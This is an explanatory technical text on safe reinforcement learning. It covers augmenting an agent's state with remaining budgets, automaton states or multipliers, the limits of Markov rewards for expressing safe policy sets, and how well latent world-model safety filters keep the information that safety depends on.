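With two budgets, a robot's ability to stay safe can depend on whether its state records what it has spent. Suppose it has one unit of fuel and one unit of time to spare. Its first step uses up one of them at random, and at the second step it must choose which to spend. A robot that remembers which one it used can spend the other, but one that sees only its position overspends in half of the episodes, whatever it does. The two-junction example has the same problem, but here the robot sees everything about its surroundings.

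### Sauté RL in experiments

Sootla and colleagues compared Sauté RL with methods that bound the average cost: CPO and algorithms that add a Lagrange penalty. They trained each method five times and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. In a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30, the Sauté versions of three standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC) stayed within the budget in every test episode. CPO and the Lagrangian versions exceeded it in some episodes.

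The next table shows results measured during training on two harder tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm has to avoid a region. In Point Goal, a wheeled robot drives to a target near a hazard. All the methods build on TRPO.

| Method | Reacher, budget 10: average cost | Reacher: 99th percentile | Point Goal, budget 20: average cost | Point Goal: 99th percentile | Point Goal: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
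| TRPO, no constraint | 18.2 | 19.4 | 16.2 | 55.1 | 2.89 |
| CPO | 10.0 | 13.2 | 17.9 | 58.0 | 2.93 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 6.4 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 55.1 | 2.96 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.77 |

In Point Goal, CPO and Lagrangian TRPO met the budget of 20 on average, but at least a tenth of their episodes had a cost of 52 or more. Sauté TRPO removed nearly all of these episodes, with slightly lower return. Its average cost was 0.19 and at least 99% of its episodes had no cost, so the episodes that did have a cost averaged at least 19. Tests of the finished policies in this environment also included a few episodes over budget. The guarantee of probability one applies to the exact solution with an infinite penalty, which a trained network only approximates.

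A policy can also meet a bound on average safety cost while being much less safe from some starting points than from others. On a double pendulum with no randomness after the start, CPO and Lagrangian TRPO learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average safety cost met the bound, but in some episodes the cost was about as high as for an agent with no constraint.

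Sootla and colleagues also removed z from the state but kept the penalty. On the double pendulum, the agent became cautious, left part of the budget unused and did much worse at the task, as the delivery robot does when it sees only its position. On the single pendulum, removing z did little harm because all test episodes started near the same position. The remaining budget at any given moment was therefore almost the same in every episode, and the agent could infer it from the state.

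Since the budget is the starting value of z, one policy can work for several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, though they exceeded the limit in some episodes. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 satisfied the constraint more reliably.

Sauté RL doesn't prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* addresses this with Simmer, which starts training with a strict budget and gradually raises it to the real one. Simmer is based on the empirical observation that agents with smaller budgets have smaller bursts of cost while they learn. In one version, a controller like those used in thermostats adjusts the budget by comparing the observed cost with a reference schedule. In the other, a small Q-learning agent chooses whether to raise, keep or lower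 the budget after each round of training. Sootla and colleagues report fewer violations during training, but an agent that starts without a model of its environment will almost certainly still have some.

### Limits on every moment

A limit on the running total at every moment is called an anytime constraint. If costs are never negative, it is the same as a limit on the final total, because the total never falls. The two differ when the agent can regain budget. Suppose an electric van has a battery of 10 units, and its route uses 12 units and then recharges 5. The net use is 7, but the battery runs out before the van can recharge. The remaining budget is still the right variable to record, as long as the agent checks it at every step.

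Other limits apply to each step separately, such as a limit on the force with which a robot touches a person. If no step may ever exceed the limit, the state needs no extra variable. The agent only has to avoid the states and actions that exceed it, which form a failure set on the original state.

Memory is useful when the limit applies to the expected largest cost. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds the largest cost so far, M, to the state and records its increase at each step, max(cost − M, 0). If M starts at 0 and the costs are 2, 5, 3 and 7, the increases are 2, 3, 0 and 2, which add up to 7, the largest cost. Because the maximum is now written as a sum, algorithms for constrained MDPs apply on the augmented state.

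The agent can use M to make better choices. After a contact of force 5, another contact of force 5 doesn't raise the maximum, so an agent that knows M may take a route that would otherwise be too rough.

Bounding the expected maximum cost is stricter than bounding the expected cost at each step, which is where Zhao and colleagues start. If a cost of 1 falls on one random step out of ten, the expected cost of each step is 0.1, but the expected maximum is 1. The expected maximum is still an average over episodes, so some episodes can exceed the limit.

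### Rules about sequences of events

Many rules concern the order of events, such as "after entering the laboratory, wash within ten steps". A *finite automaton* can track such a rule by moving between a fixed number of states as events happen. For the washing rule, it needs a state for "nothing to do", one for each number of steps left before the deadline, and one for "rule broken".

A *regular safety property* is a rule that a finite automaton can monitor and whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. Each state of the *product MDP* is a pair (s, q) of the ground state s and the automaton's state q. The agent breaks the rule exactly when the pair reaches a state that marks a violation, so the probability of breaking the rule in the original environment equals the probability of reaching one of these states in the product. A policy that depends only on the pair can do as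 well as one that remembers more of the past.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a shield on the product MDP. The agent learns a task policy, which is trained to maximise reward, and a backup policy, which minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy. If the risk is below the allowance for that step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The allowances add up to at most ε, the accepted probability of breaking the rule in an episode.

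The method works in three modes. In the exact mode the agent knows the transition probabilities, in the model-based mode it estimates them by counting, and in the model-free mode it learns the risk of each action directly.

The main theorem states that the shielded agent breaks the rule with probability at most ε. The proof omits the risk that the backup policy breaks the rule before the shield accepts an action. Suppose ε is 5% and the backup policy has a 4% chance of failing at the first step. The agent's own actions after that step can add almost 5 percentage points of risk, for a total of nearly 9%. The bound holds if the backup policy has no risk from the starting state. In general, the total risk is at most ε plus the backup policy's risk from that state.

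One experiment uses a slippery grid of 225 squares, where the agent earns reward for reaching coloured squares. After it steps on a square of a certain colour, it has ten steps to reach a second kind of square and stay there for two steps. The automaton for this rule has 22 states, so the product has 225 × 22 = 4,950 states. For the learning methods, the table gives averages over the last 100 episodes of ten training runs.

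| Method | Return | Episodes that keep the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no constraint | 32.7 | 0% |
| Q-learning with a fixed penalty | 22.4 | 94.7% |
| CPO | 11.3 | 97.4% |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 21.3 | 97.9% |
| RECREG, model-free | 26.5 | 97.9% |
| RECREG, model-based | 23.2 | 99.6% |
| RECREG, exact | 26.3 | 99.7% |

Goodall and Belardinelli give the target for this environment as 99% in their tables and 97.5% in an appendix. The exact and model-based modes met both targets, and the model-free mode met only the lower one. In a larger environment, a Pacman game with 8,124 states and a 99% target, the model-free mode kept the rule in only 89.4% of episodes. The model-based mode reached 98.4% but collected almost no reward. The rule was to avoid the ghost, which needs no memory, so the difficulty came from learning in a large state space.

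In the video game Seaquest, the agent sees only images, and the product with the automaton would be far too large. Goodall and Belardinelli use the automaton only to produce a cost signal during training, so its state isn't part of the input and a recurrent network has to learn to keep track of the rule. One rule required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Their agent broke it about a seventh as often as an agent with no constraint, with a similar return. An earlier shielding method on the same kind of network did about as well.

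### The price in states

Every variable in the state multiplies the number of situations the agent has to learn about. Tracking a damage budget of Δ needs only Δ + 1 copies of the original state space, but tracking damage of arbitrary size can need far more. If successive steps can cause damage of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, n steps can produce 2ⁿ different totals.

When a safety rule depends on the past, computing the best policy can be hard even if the environment has no randomness. Suppose an agent passes n items one by one, each with a value and a weight, and may take or leave each, but the total weight must stay within a budget. Maximizing the total value is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Finding a safe policy is easy here, because the agent can leave everything.

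With two budgets, even deciding whether a safe policy exists can be hard. Suppose the agent must load parcels into two vans, each able to carry exactly half the total weight. A safe policy exists only if the parcels can be divided into two groups of equal weight, and deciding whether they can is NP-complete.

A designer can limit the number of possible cost totals by rounding every cost up to a multiple of a small unit. Rounding up never understates the total, so a policy that is safe with the rounded costs is also safe with the true ones. Over 100 steps, with a unit of 0.1% of the budget, rounding adds less than 10% of the budget to the total.

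Sliding-window rules also enlarge the state. Such a rule requires every block of w consecutive actions to satisfy a condition, so the agent has to know its last w − 1 actions. With five possible actions and a ten-step window, there are 5⁹ = 1,953,125 such histories, and each extra step multiplies the number by five.

Often the state doesn't need to distinguish every possible history. Suppose the agent may send at most two radio messages in any 30 steps. The last 29 steps allow 2²⁹ patterns of sending and not sending, or about 537 million. An agent that has kept the rule so far has sent none, one or two messages in those steps, which leaves 1 + 29 + 406 = 436 patterns. An automaton for this rule needs only one state for each of these patterns and one more for "rule broken".

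*Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili, 2026) identifies a case where the agent needs no history. Suppose a heater may use at most 6 units of energy in any three consecutive hours. It can use any amount within a range, each extra unit brings no more benefit than the last, and the order of the hours doesn't affect the limit. Using 2 units every hour is then at least as good as using 6, 0 and 0, and it requires no record of past use.

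In general, the constraint must be convex, so that the average of any two permitted windows is also permitted. It must also still hold when the first action of a window moves to the end. Averaging all such rotations of a plan gives a permitted constant action that earns at least as much as the plan. Repeating the best constant action is therefore optimal if the total number of steps is a multiple of w. Otherwise, the loss is at most proportional to w, however long the task lasts.

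An agent that doesn't know in advance which constant action is best can get stuck with the wrong one. Hosseini and colleagues construct a case where two constant actions are both allowed but every way of switching between them breaks the rule.

For windows without this symmetry, they use the recent actions as the state. Their bound on the reward lost while learning depends on the number of features that determine the reward and on how many steps the agent needs to get from one history to another, but not on the number of histories. This is possible because the agent knows exactly how each action changes the history and has to learn only the reward, which doesn't depend on the history. The planner still has to work through the histories, so the method saves data but not computation.

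*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) uses the same idea for bounds on long-run average cost. It adds the running total of violations to the state and penalizes further violations more heavily as this total grows, up to a cap. Over 10,000 steps, the total can take about four million values on the paper's grid, but it changes in a known way, so the agent has to estimate only the transitions between the original states. Both the lost reward and the total violation grow as the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

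Yu and colleagues add the running total to the state to help the agent learn. They assume, as in Altman's setting, that some policy on the original state is optimal, so the total doesn't make a better policy expressible. The usual approach adjusts the size of the penalty during training, so the reward function keeps changing while the agent learns. Making the penalty depend on a variable in the state keeps the reward function fixed.

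RECREG reduces the data it needs in a similar way. Its model-based mode counts transitions between the original states and adds the automaton's state afterwards. RECREG also reuses each step the agent takes as experience for every automaton state, since the designer knows how the automaton would have moved from each one. When Goodall and Belardinelli switched this reuse off in the model-free mode, the agent learned much more slowly and followed the rule less often. Checking the risk of each action still takes time. On the 225-square grid, the program ran at about 2,000 steps per second in the exact and model-free modes, and at 525 in the model-based mode.

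### Tail risk needs the right variable

Between a bound on the average and a bound on every episode lies a bound on the worst episodes. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share q of episodes, such as the worst 5%. If C is the total cost of an episode, it equals

min over ν of ( ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / q ).

*Sauté RL* describes an established way to minimise this quantity. The method adds a variable that follows the same update as z but starts at the threshold ν instead of the budget. For a fixed ν, only the cost beyond ν matters, so the agent can choose its action from the current state and the amount of ν that remains. The designer searches for the best ν. Choosing the policy and choosing ν are both minimisations, so their order makes no difference. Sootla and colleagues caution that the proofs they know of cover minimising tail risk. It may still be open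 whether the current state and the remaining ν are enough when tail risk is a constraint on an agent that maximises reward.

Another augmentation records the fraction of episodes continuing from the current state that are among the worst, instead of an amount of cost. It can give a wrong answer, although the two approaches sound equivalent.

Suppose a robot goes to bay A or bay B with equal probability, and the aim is to minimise the average cost of the worst half of episodes. At B the cost is always 3. At A the robot can accept a fixed cost of 5 or take a gamble that costs 8 or 0 with equal probability. If it accepts the 5, the worst half consists of the episodes at A, so the average is 5. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the quarter of episodes that cost 8 and an equal number that cost 3, so the average is 5.5. Choosing between the two at random gives an average between 5 and 5.5,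 so the lowest achievable value is 5.

The method that tracks shares works backwards. For each bay and each possible share, it finds the action with the lowest cost. It then splits the worst episodes between the bays to make the total as high as possible. Here, that means counting 80% of the episodes at A and 20% of those at B among the worst. At A, either action contributes 4, since the certain cost gives 0.8 × 5 and the gamble gives 0.5 × 8. B contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the method reports a tail cost of 4.6, which no policy can achieve.

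The error arises because the method lets the robot choose a different action at A for each split, whereas a real robot has to settle on one way of acting before anyone knows which episodes will turn out worst. If the safety limit on the tail cost were 4.8, the method would classify the limit as achievable, but the robot would exceed it whatever it did at A.

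## Can a reward defined on the state single out the safe policies?

Adding a variable to the state lets a policy follow rules that depend on the past, but the agent still has to learn which policies are acceptable. It normally learns this from a reward r(s, a) that depends only on the current state and action. Ideally, the optimal policies under this reward would be exactly the safe ones.

If the safety requirement is never to enter the failure set, a reward defined on the ground state can always single out the safe policies. The reward is −1 for every step in the failure set and 0 for every other step, so from a viable start the optimal policies are exactly the ones that never fail. On a coarser state, or with a different safety requirement, there may be no such reward, even if the state can express a safe policy.

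### Two pumps

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe a task as a *set of acceptable policies*, meaning any non-empty set of deterministic policies. A reward expresses the set if all acceptable policies have the same return from the start state and every other policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

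Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. It could be framed as a safety problem in which a robot visits cooling pump 1 and then cooling pump 2, switching each on or off. Exactly one pump must end up running, because the plant overheats with both off and loses power with both on. The robot's state is its location. The safe policies are "on, then off" and "off, then on".

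A policy's return is the reward at pump 1 plus the discounted reward at pump 2, and each reward depends only on what the robot does at that pump. Therefore

V(on, off) + V(off, on) = V(on, on) + V(off, off),

because both sides add up the same four rewards. If each safe policy had a higher return than each unsafe one, the left side would be larger. No reward on the robot's location can express the safe set, even in the looser version.

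The designer could still reward the robot for switching pump 1 on and pump 2 off, which would make that one safe policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. But the robot then can't choose the other safe policy, even if pump 2 is cheaper to run.

The obstacle disappears if the state also records whether pump 1 is running. The reward can then be 1 for switching pump 2 off when pump 1 is running, 1 for switching pump 2 on when pump 1 is off, and 0 otherwise. A policy earns the maximum reward if and only if it leaves exactly one pump running. The ground state always included this information about pump 1, but the location-only representation left it out.

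### Which sets of policies a reward can express

For any reward, each state has a set of best actions, and a policy is optimal from the start if it picks one of them in every state it reaches. An agent can therefore combine any best action in one state with any best action in another. Skalse and Abate prove that a set of policies can be the optimal set of some reward only if it has this form. The safe policies have this form under the ban on failure, where the best actions are the ones that preserve viability. They don't have it at the pumps, where both actions are acceptable in both places but only in certain combinations, so no reward defined on the state can single them out.

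Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a reward for a set of acceptable policies or reports that there is none:

1. List the *fringe*, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. For each acceptable and fringe policy, compute how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards.
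3. Solve a linear program for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and every fringe policy a return at least ε lower, with ε as large as possible.
4. Return the rewards if ε is above zero. Otherwise, report that no reward exists.

In the pump example, the fringe is "on, on" and "off, off". The equation above forces ε to be zero or less, so the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

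The algorithm can ignore unacceptable policies outside the fringe because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. If the constraints hold, the optimal policy must be acceptable, since otherwise the path to it from an acceptable policy would pass through the fringe, where returns are lower than those of acceptable policies. The path from an unacceptable policy to the optimal one also passes through the fringe, so the unacceptable policy's return is no higher than that of some fringe policy.

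The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the number of acceptable policies, but the number of acceptable policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. If the rewards may take only a fixed, finite set of values, a closely related version of the problem is NP-hard.

Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that singled them out. The share with such a reward fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

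In a grid world where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time, the two acceptable policies are very cautious next to a fire. They choose moves that can't lead into it and rely on slips to make progress. Q-learning with a designed reward soon found one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The designer has to know the acceptable policies and the transition probabilities in advance, so the reward-design algorithm can be used to communicate a safe policy but not to discover one.

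### Why weighting reward against cost can fail

Under a bound on expected cost, the best policy may have to randomise. In the earlier example with a cost limit of 0.1, it takes the action with reward 1 and cost 1 only 10% of the time. If the agent instead maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, that action is worth 1 − λ and the other is worth 0. The agent then always takes the costly action if λ is below 1 and never takes it if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every policy is optimal, including the one that always incurs the cost.

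No reward on the state can make a randomised policy the only optimum, because every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy (Szepesvári, 2020, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*). *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a fixed reward on states and actions cannot express a broader class of goals, which includes constrained MDPs.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a robot that monitors two regions, R1 and R2. It must spend at least a third of its time in each, and as much of the rest as possible in R0. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. Choosing by coin flip in every state solves the task, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

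Suppose a step in R0 earns 1, a step in R1 earns λ₁ and a step in R2 earns λ₂.

| Weights | What the robot learns to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R0 as often as possible | R1 and R2 together get half the time, but need two thirds |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R1 | R2 gets no time |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R2 | R1 gets no time |
| Both equal to 1 | Anything | Every policy is optimal |

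The remaining ties don't single out the coin-flipping policy either. The state can express the best policy, but no weighting makes it the only optimum.

### Making the multipliers part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by adding the multipliers to the state. During training, the agent practises with many different values of λ₁ and λ₂ and learns the best behaviour for each, using any standard algorithm. When it is deployed, the multipliers start at zero and change after every period of T steps:

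λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η × (share of the period spent in Rᵢ − required share)),

where η is a step size. A multiplier therefore rises while the robot neglects a region and falls while it does more than it has to. With η = 0.5 and a required share of one third, a period with no time in R1 raises λ₁ by about 0.17, and a period spent entirely in R1 lowers it by about 0.33. Once λ₁ is above 1 and above λ₂, the robot goes to R1 and stays until the multipliers change enough. The multipliers act as a memory of how far it has fallen behind on each requirement.

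The robot meets the requirements by switching between policies, none of which meets them alone. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages satisfy every constraint with probability one, and that the expected objective falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies all the constraints by some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that each period gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average.

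In a larger test, a robot in a 10 × 10 square had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

Primal–dual methods, which adjust the multipliers and the policy together, can produce the same switching, but they have to relearn the policy for each switch. In the three-state task, a primal–dual method took about 8,000 rollouts to switch after λ₁ passed 1, while the augmented policy switched immediately.

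The guarantee covers only averages over unlimited time. With a constraint on collisions, the agent could drive recklessly until the multiplier rose and then carefully until it fell. Multipliers therefore suit requirements like patrol time or energy use better than a ban on failure.

### Other ways to specify an objective

A reward can also fail by ranking imperfect policies wrongly. Training seldom finds the exact optimum, so Skalse and Abate ask whether a reward can reproduce a whole ranking of policies. They find three kinds of objective that it usually can't:

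- **Several rewards at once.** A single reward can reproduce the ranking only if it is a weighted sum of the separate rewards. This rules out "meet the safety threshold first, then maximise reward", unless every policy meets the threshold, no policy can exceed it, or the two rewards already rank policies the same way.
- **Aversion to risk.** Someone may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. But no second reward can make the agent's return equal to one of the standard risk-averse functions of the original return, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more.
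- **Keeping options open.** "Always be able to return to the start" depends on what the agent could do, and so on the environment's transitions. In each environment some reward gives the right ranking, but no single reward does so in all of them.

The last limitation applies to an instruction to stay in the viable set, because the transitions determine which states are viable. It doesn't apply to a penalty for failure itself.

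*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective by the policy rankings they can produce. The table compares some of them with *Markov reward*, a discounted reward on the latest transition.

| Formalism | How it scores a policy | Compared with Markov reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Reward also depends on the state of a finite automaton | Strictly more expressive |
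| Regularised reward | Reward minus a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities | Strictly more expressive |
| Function of the expected return | For example, 1 if the return reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise | Strictly more expressive |
| Function of the whole trajectory | Average score over trajectories | Strictly more expressive |
| Function of several expected returns | Any combination of the returns | Strictly more expressive |
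| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a logical formula about the trajectory is true | Incomparable |
| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Incomparable |

Markov rewards and logical formulas are "incomparable", meaning that each can produce rankings of policies that the other can't. Suppose a formula requires the agent never to fail, and a policy takes a slightly risky action with probability p at every step. For any p above zero, the agent eventually fails, so the policy scores 0. At p = 0 it scores 1. A discounted return changes smoothly with p, so it can't reproduce this jump. A Markov reward can strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, but a formula can't, because it is either true or false for each trajectory.

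Reward machines, regularised reward, functions of the expected return, temporal logic and limit averages are also incomparable with one another. The formalisms at the top of the ordering can express much more, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of them is practical to optimise in general. To express every function of the visit frequencies, their construction needs one reward for each combination of state, action and next state, or 40,000 rewards for 100 states and four actions. The comparison covers only policies that depend only on the current state.

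Using several rewards can replace memory at the pumps. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some multidimensional reward. One signal can count the pumps switched on and another the pumps switched off, with each total required to be at least 1. Only the two safe policies among the four deterministic ones meet this requirement. But a robot that flips a coin at each pump also meets it, because its expected total is 1 on both signals, and that robot leaves the plant in danger half the time.

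### When reward is enough

The *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton put forward, holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when this is true. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and show that a reward can represent it exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms:

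1. *Completeness*: one can compare any two distributions.
2. *Transitivity*: preferences don't go round in a circle.
3. *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
4. *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a discount of zero or more, which may depend on the step.

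The first four axioms are the classic ones from expected utility theory. They are enough to define a reward as the change in utility at each step, but this reward may depend on the whole history. The fifth allows a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action.

The pump example violates the fifth axiom. "Off" is better at pump 2 if pump 1 is on, and "on" is better if pump 1 is off, so the earlier step reverses the preference instead of scaling it. A richer state fixes this. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, resolved the original two-state example with a simple state construction. *Rewarding Behaviors*, by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, had already given an algorithm that turns a decision process with certain history-dependent rewards into an equivalent MDP with Markov reward. These methods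 enlarge the state space, as automaton products do.

A richer state does not help a reward express a bound on expected cost, because such bounds violate the independence axiom. Suppose expected cost can be at most 0.5. Option A earns 1 at no cost, option B earns 3 at a cost of 1, and option C earns nothing at no cost. A is better than B because B exceeds the bound. But an even mixture of B and C earns 1.5 at an expected cost of 0.5, while an even mixture of A and C earns only 0.5. Mixing each option with C reverses the preference, because C lowers the expected cost of choosing B enough to meet the bound. These options already describe complete histories, so adding memory to the state changes nothing.

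Requiring a budget to hold in every episode satisfies the independence axiom but violates the continuity axiom. If A and B stay within the budget and C exceeds it, no mixture of A and C that gives C any chance is as good as B. The theory behind Sauté RL therefore uses an infinite penalty.

In a finite MDP, a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe, provided a safe policy exists. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the expected number of failures under the unsafe ones can't be arbitrarily close to zero. But the penalty needed depends on the environment. If a shortcut earns 1 more than the safe route and leads to failure once in a million trips, the penalty must be more than a million. A designer who doesn't know how small the risks are can't be sure any particular penalty is large enough.

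## Do learned representations keep the information that safety needs?

In the previous sections, a designer chose the state variables, such as a speed, a remaining budget or the state of an automaton. A robot that works from camera images usually learns its state from data instead, so its designer can't directly read off which facts the state contains. A fact that safety depends on may be missing because the sensors never recorded it or because training discarded it. Even when the state contains enough information, the robot's learned model may predict wrongly how the state will change.

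### A safety filter inside a world model

A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recorded observations and actions to predict what happens next. Its encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called the *latent state*. Its dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) adds a failure classifier, which learns from labelled images to score each latent state, with a negative score if the state shows a failure.

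These parts are enough to train a safety filter. In the safety Bellman equation, the classifier's score replaces the margin and the dynamics model replaces the real transitions. A reinforcement learning algorithm then solves the equation approximately, using sequences generated by the world model. The real robot doesn't have to fail during this stage, but the recorded data must include some failures or the model can't predict them. Training produces a value for each latent state and a fallback policy that tries to keep this value high. While the robot works, the filter predicts the latent state that each proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

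Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car, for which they could compute the true viable set on a grid. The car drives at a constant 1 metre per second and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a car driving straight at the centre of the obstacle must start turning about half a metre before the edge. The latent filter received an image and the car's heading. For comparison, they trained another filter by the same method on the car's true position and heading.

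| | Latent filter | Filter on the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states classified as safe, as a share of all states | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Safe states classified as unsafe, as a share of all states | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| F1 score, which combines both errors (1 is perfect) | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Safe starts from which the fallback policy avoided the obstacle | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

The latent filter probably came this close because the task is fully observable. The image shows the car's position, the heading is given as a number, and the speed never changes.

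In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded sequence, the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks lay flat. The value function had already marked failure as unavoidable at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The arm toppled a red block in 36% of 50 trials without a filter and in 20% with the latent filter. All the other trials ended in safe lifts. A filter that used the same world model to estimate the probability of a violation was hard to tune. With a risk threshold of 0.1, the arm still toppled blocks in 28% of trials. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced this to 22%, but the arm then left the task unfinished in 70% of trials.

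The last test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,300 recorded trajectories, including 150 demonstrations with hand-labelled spills. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. A better policy spilled one sweet in 15 trials both with and without the filter, so the filter did not make it worse.

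### Facts that the camera doesn't show

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built tasks in which the camera doesn't capture information needed for safety. They distinguish an *estimation gap*, where the observations don't show whether the robot is violating the constraint now, from a *prediction gap*, where the observations show a failure once it has happened but not that it is about to happen.

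In their example of an estimation gap, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift the pan before the wax gets hotter than 72 °C. An ordinary camera may show melted wax, but it doesn't measure temperature. A filter trained on camera and infrared images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while one trained on camera images alone failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

The camera-only model's prediction errors may explain this. When it predicted 16 steps ahead on new recordings, it wrongly forecast overheating in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one of these cases, it predicted that the wax would overheat even though the arm was lifting the pan. If the model predicts as much danger from lifting as from waiting, lifting offers the fallback policy no advantage.

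Another version of the same problem appears in a simulation where a vehicle starts in a hot region and overheats if it stays too long. In the camera images, the vehicle looks burnt only after it has left the region. The camera-only filter learned to stop the vehicle inside the region, where it overheated without ever looking burnt and so met the classifier's standard for safety. A filter that also received infrared images drove the vehicle out in time.

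Kim and colleagues test the prediction gap with a robot that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice, and must not spill any. The camera shows rice on the table but not in the bottle. They let the robot pour from a full bottle 50 times and recorded the model's forecast for the short sequence of actions that caused each spill. The camera-only model gave a spill a probability below 20% in more than half of these cases. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper did so only once.

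### Measuring the gaps

Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation and the label "safe" or "unsafe" to detect an estimation gap before the robot runs. They train a simple classifier on the encoder's output and calculate what fraction of the uncertainty about the label its predictions remove. The estimate is a lower bound, because a better classifier might extract more information.

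| Input | Wax: uncertainty removed | Wax: accuracy | Rice: uncertainty removed | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 0.962 | 99.4% |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.801 | 96.9% | 0.221 | 83.8% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 0.968 | 99.5% |

The mutual-information estimate shows the camera's weakness on the wax task more clearly than accuracy does. An accuracy of 87% looks adequate next to 97%, but if 90% of images are safe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time and removes no uncertainty about whether an image is safe.

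A test of the present state can't detect a gap in prediction. In the rice task, the camera scores 0.962 on such a test because it shows spilled rice very well. Kim and colleagues therefore also test whether the model predicts the right label 16 steps ahead. On this test, the camera-only model's overall F1 score for rice was 0.988, against 0.991 with touch, so the overall score barely shows the gap. The gap is clear only in the cases where the two models disagreed, in which the model with touch was right 75% of the time.

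### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to use the better sensor only during training. Kim and colleagues gave a world model camera images as input but trained it to reconstruct the infrared images as well. This can't add information to a camera image, and the share of uncertainty removed stayed low, at 0.15. The F1 score of the model's forecasts still rose from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model that received infrared images.

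The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at less consistent times and usually earlier than necessary. When it intervened, the wax's average brightness in the infrared image was 0.52, compared with 0.70 for the filter with infrared input. The threshold for overheating was 0.75. The new filter had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it could not determine how hot the wax was.

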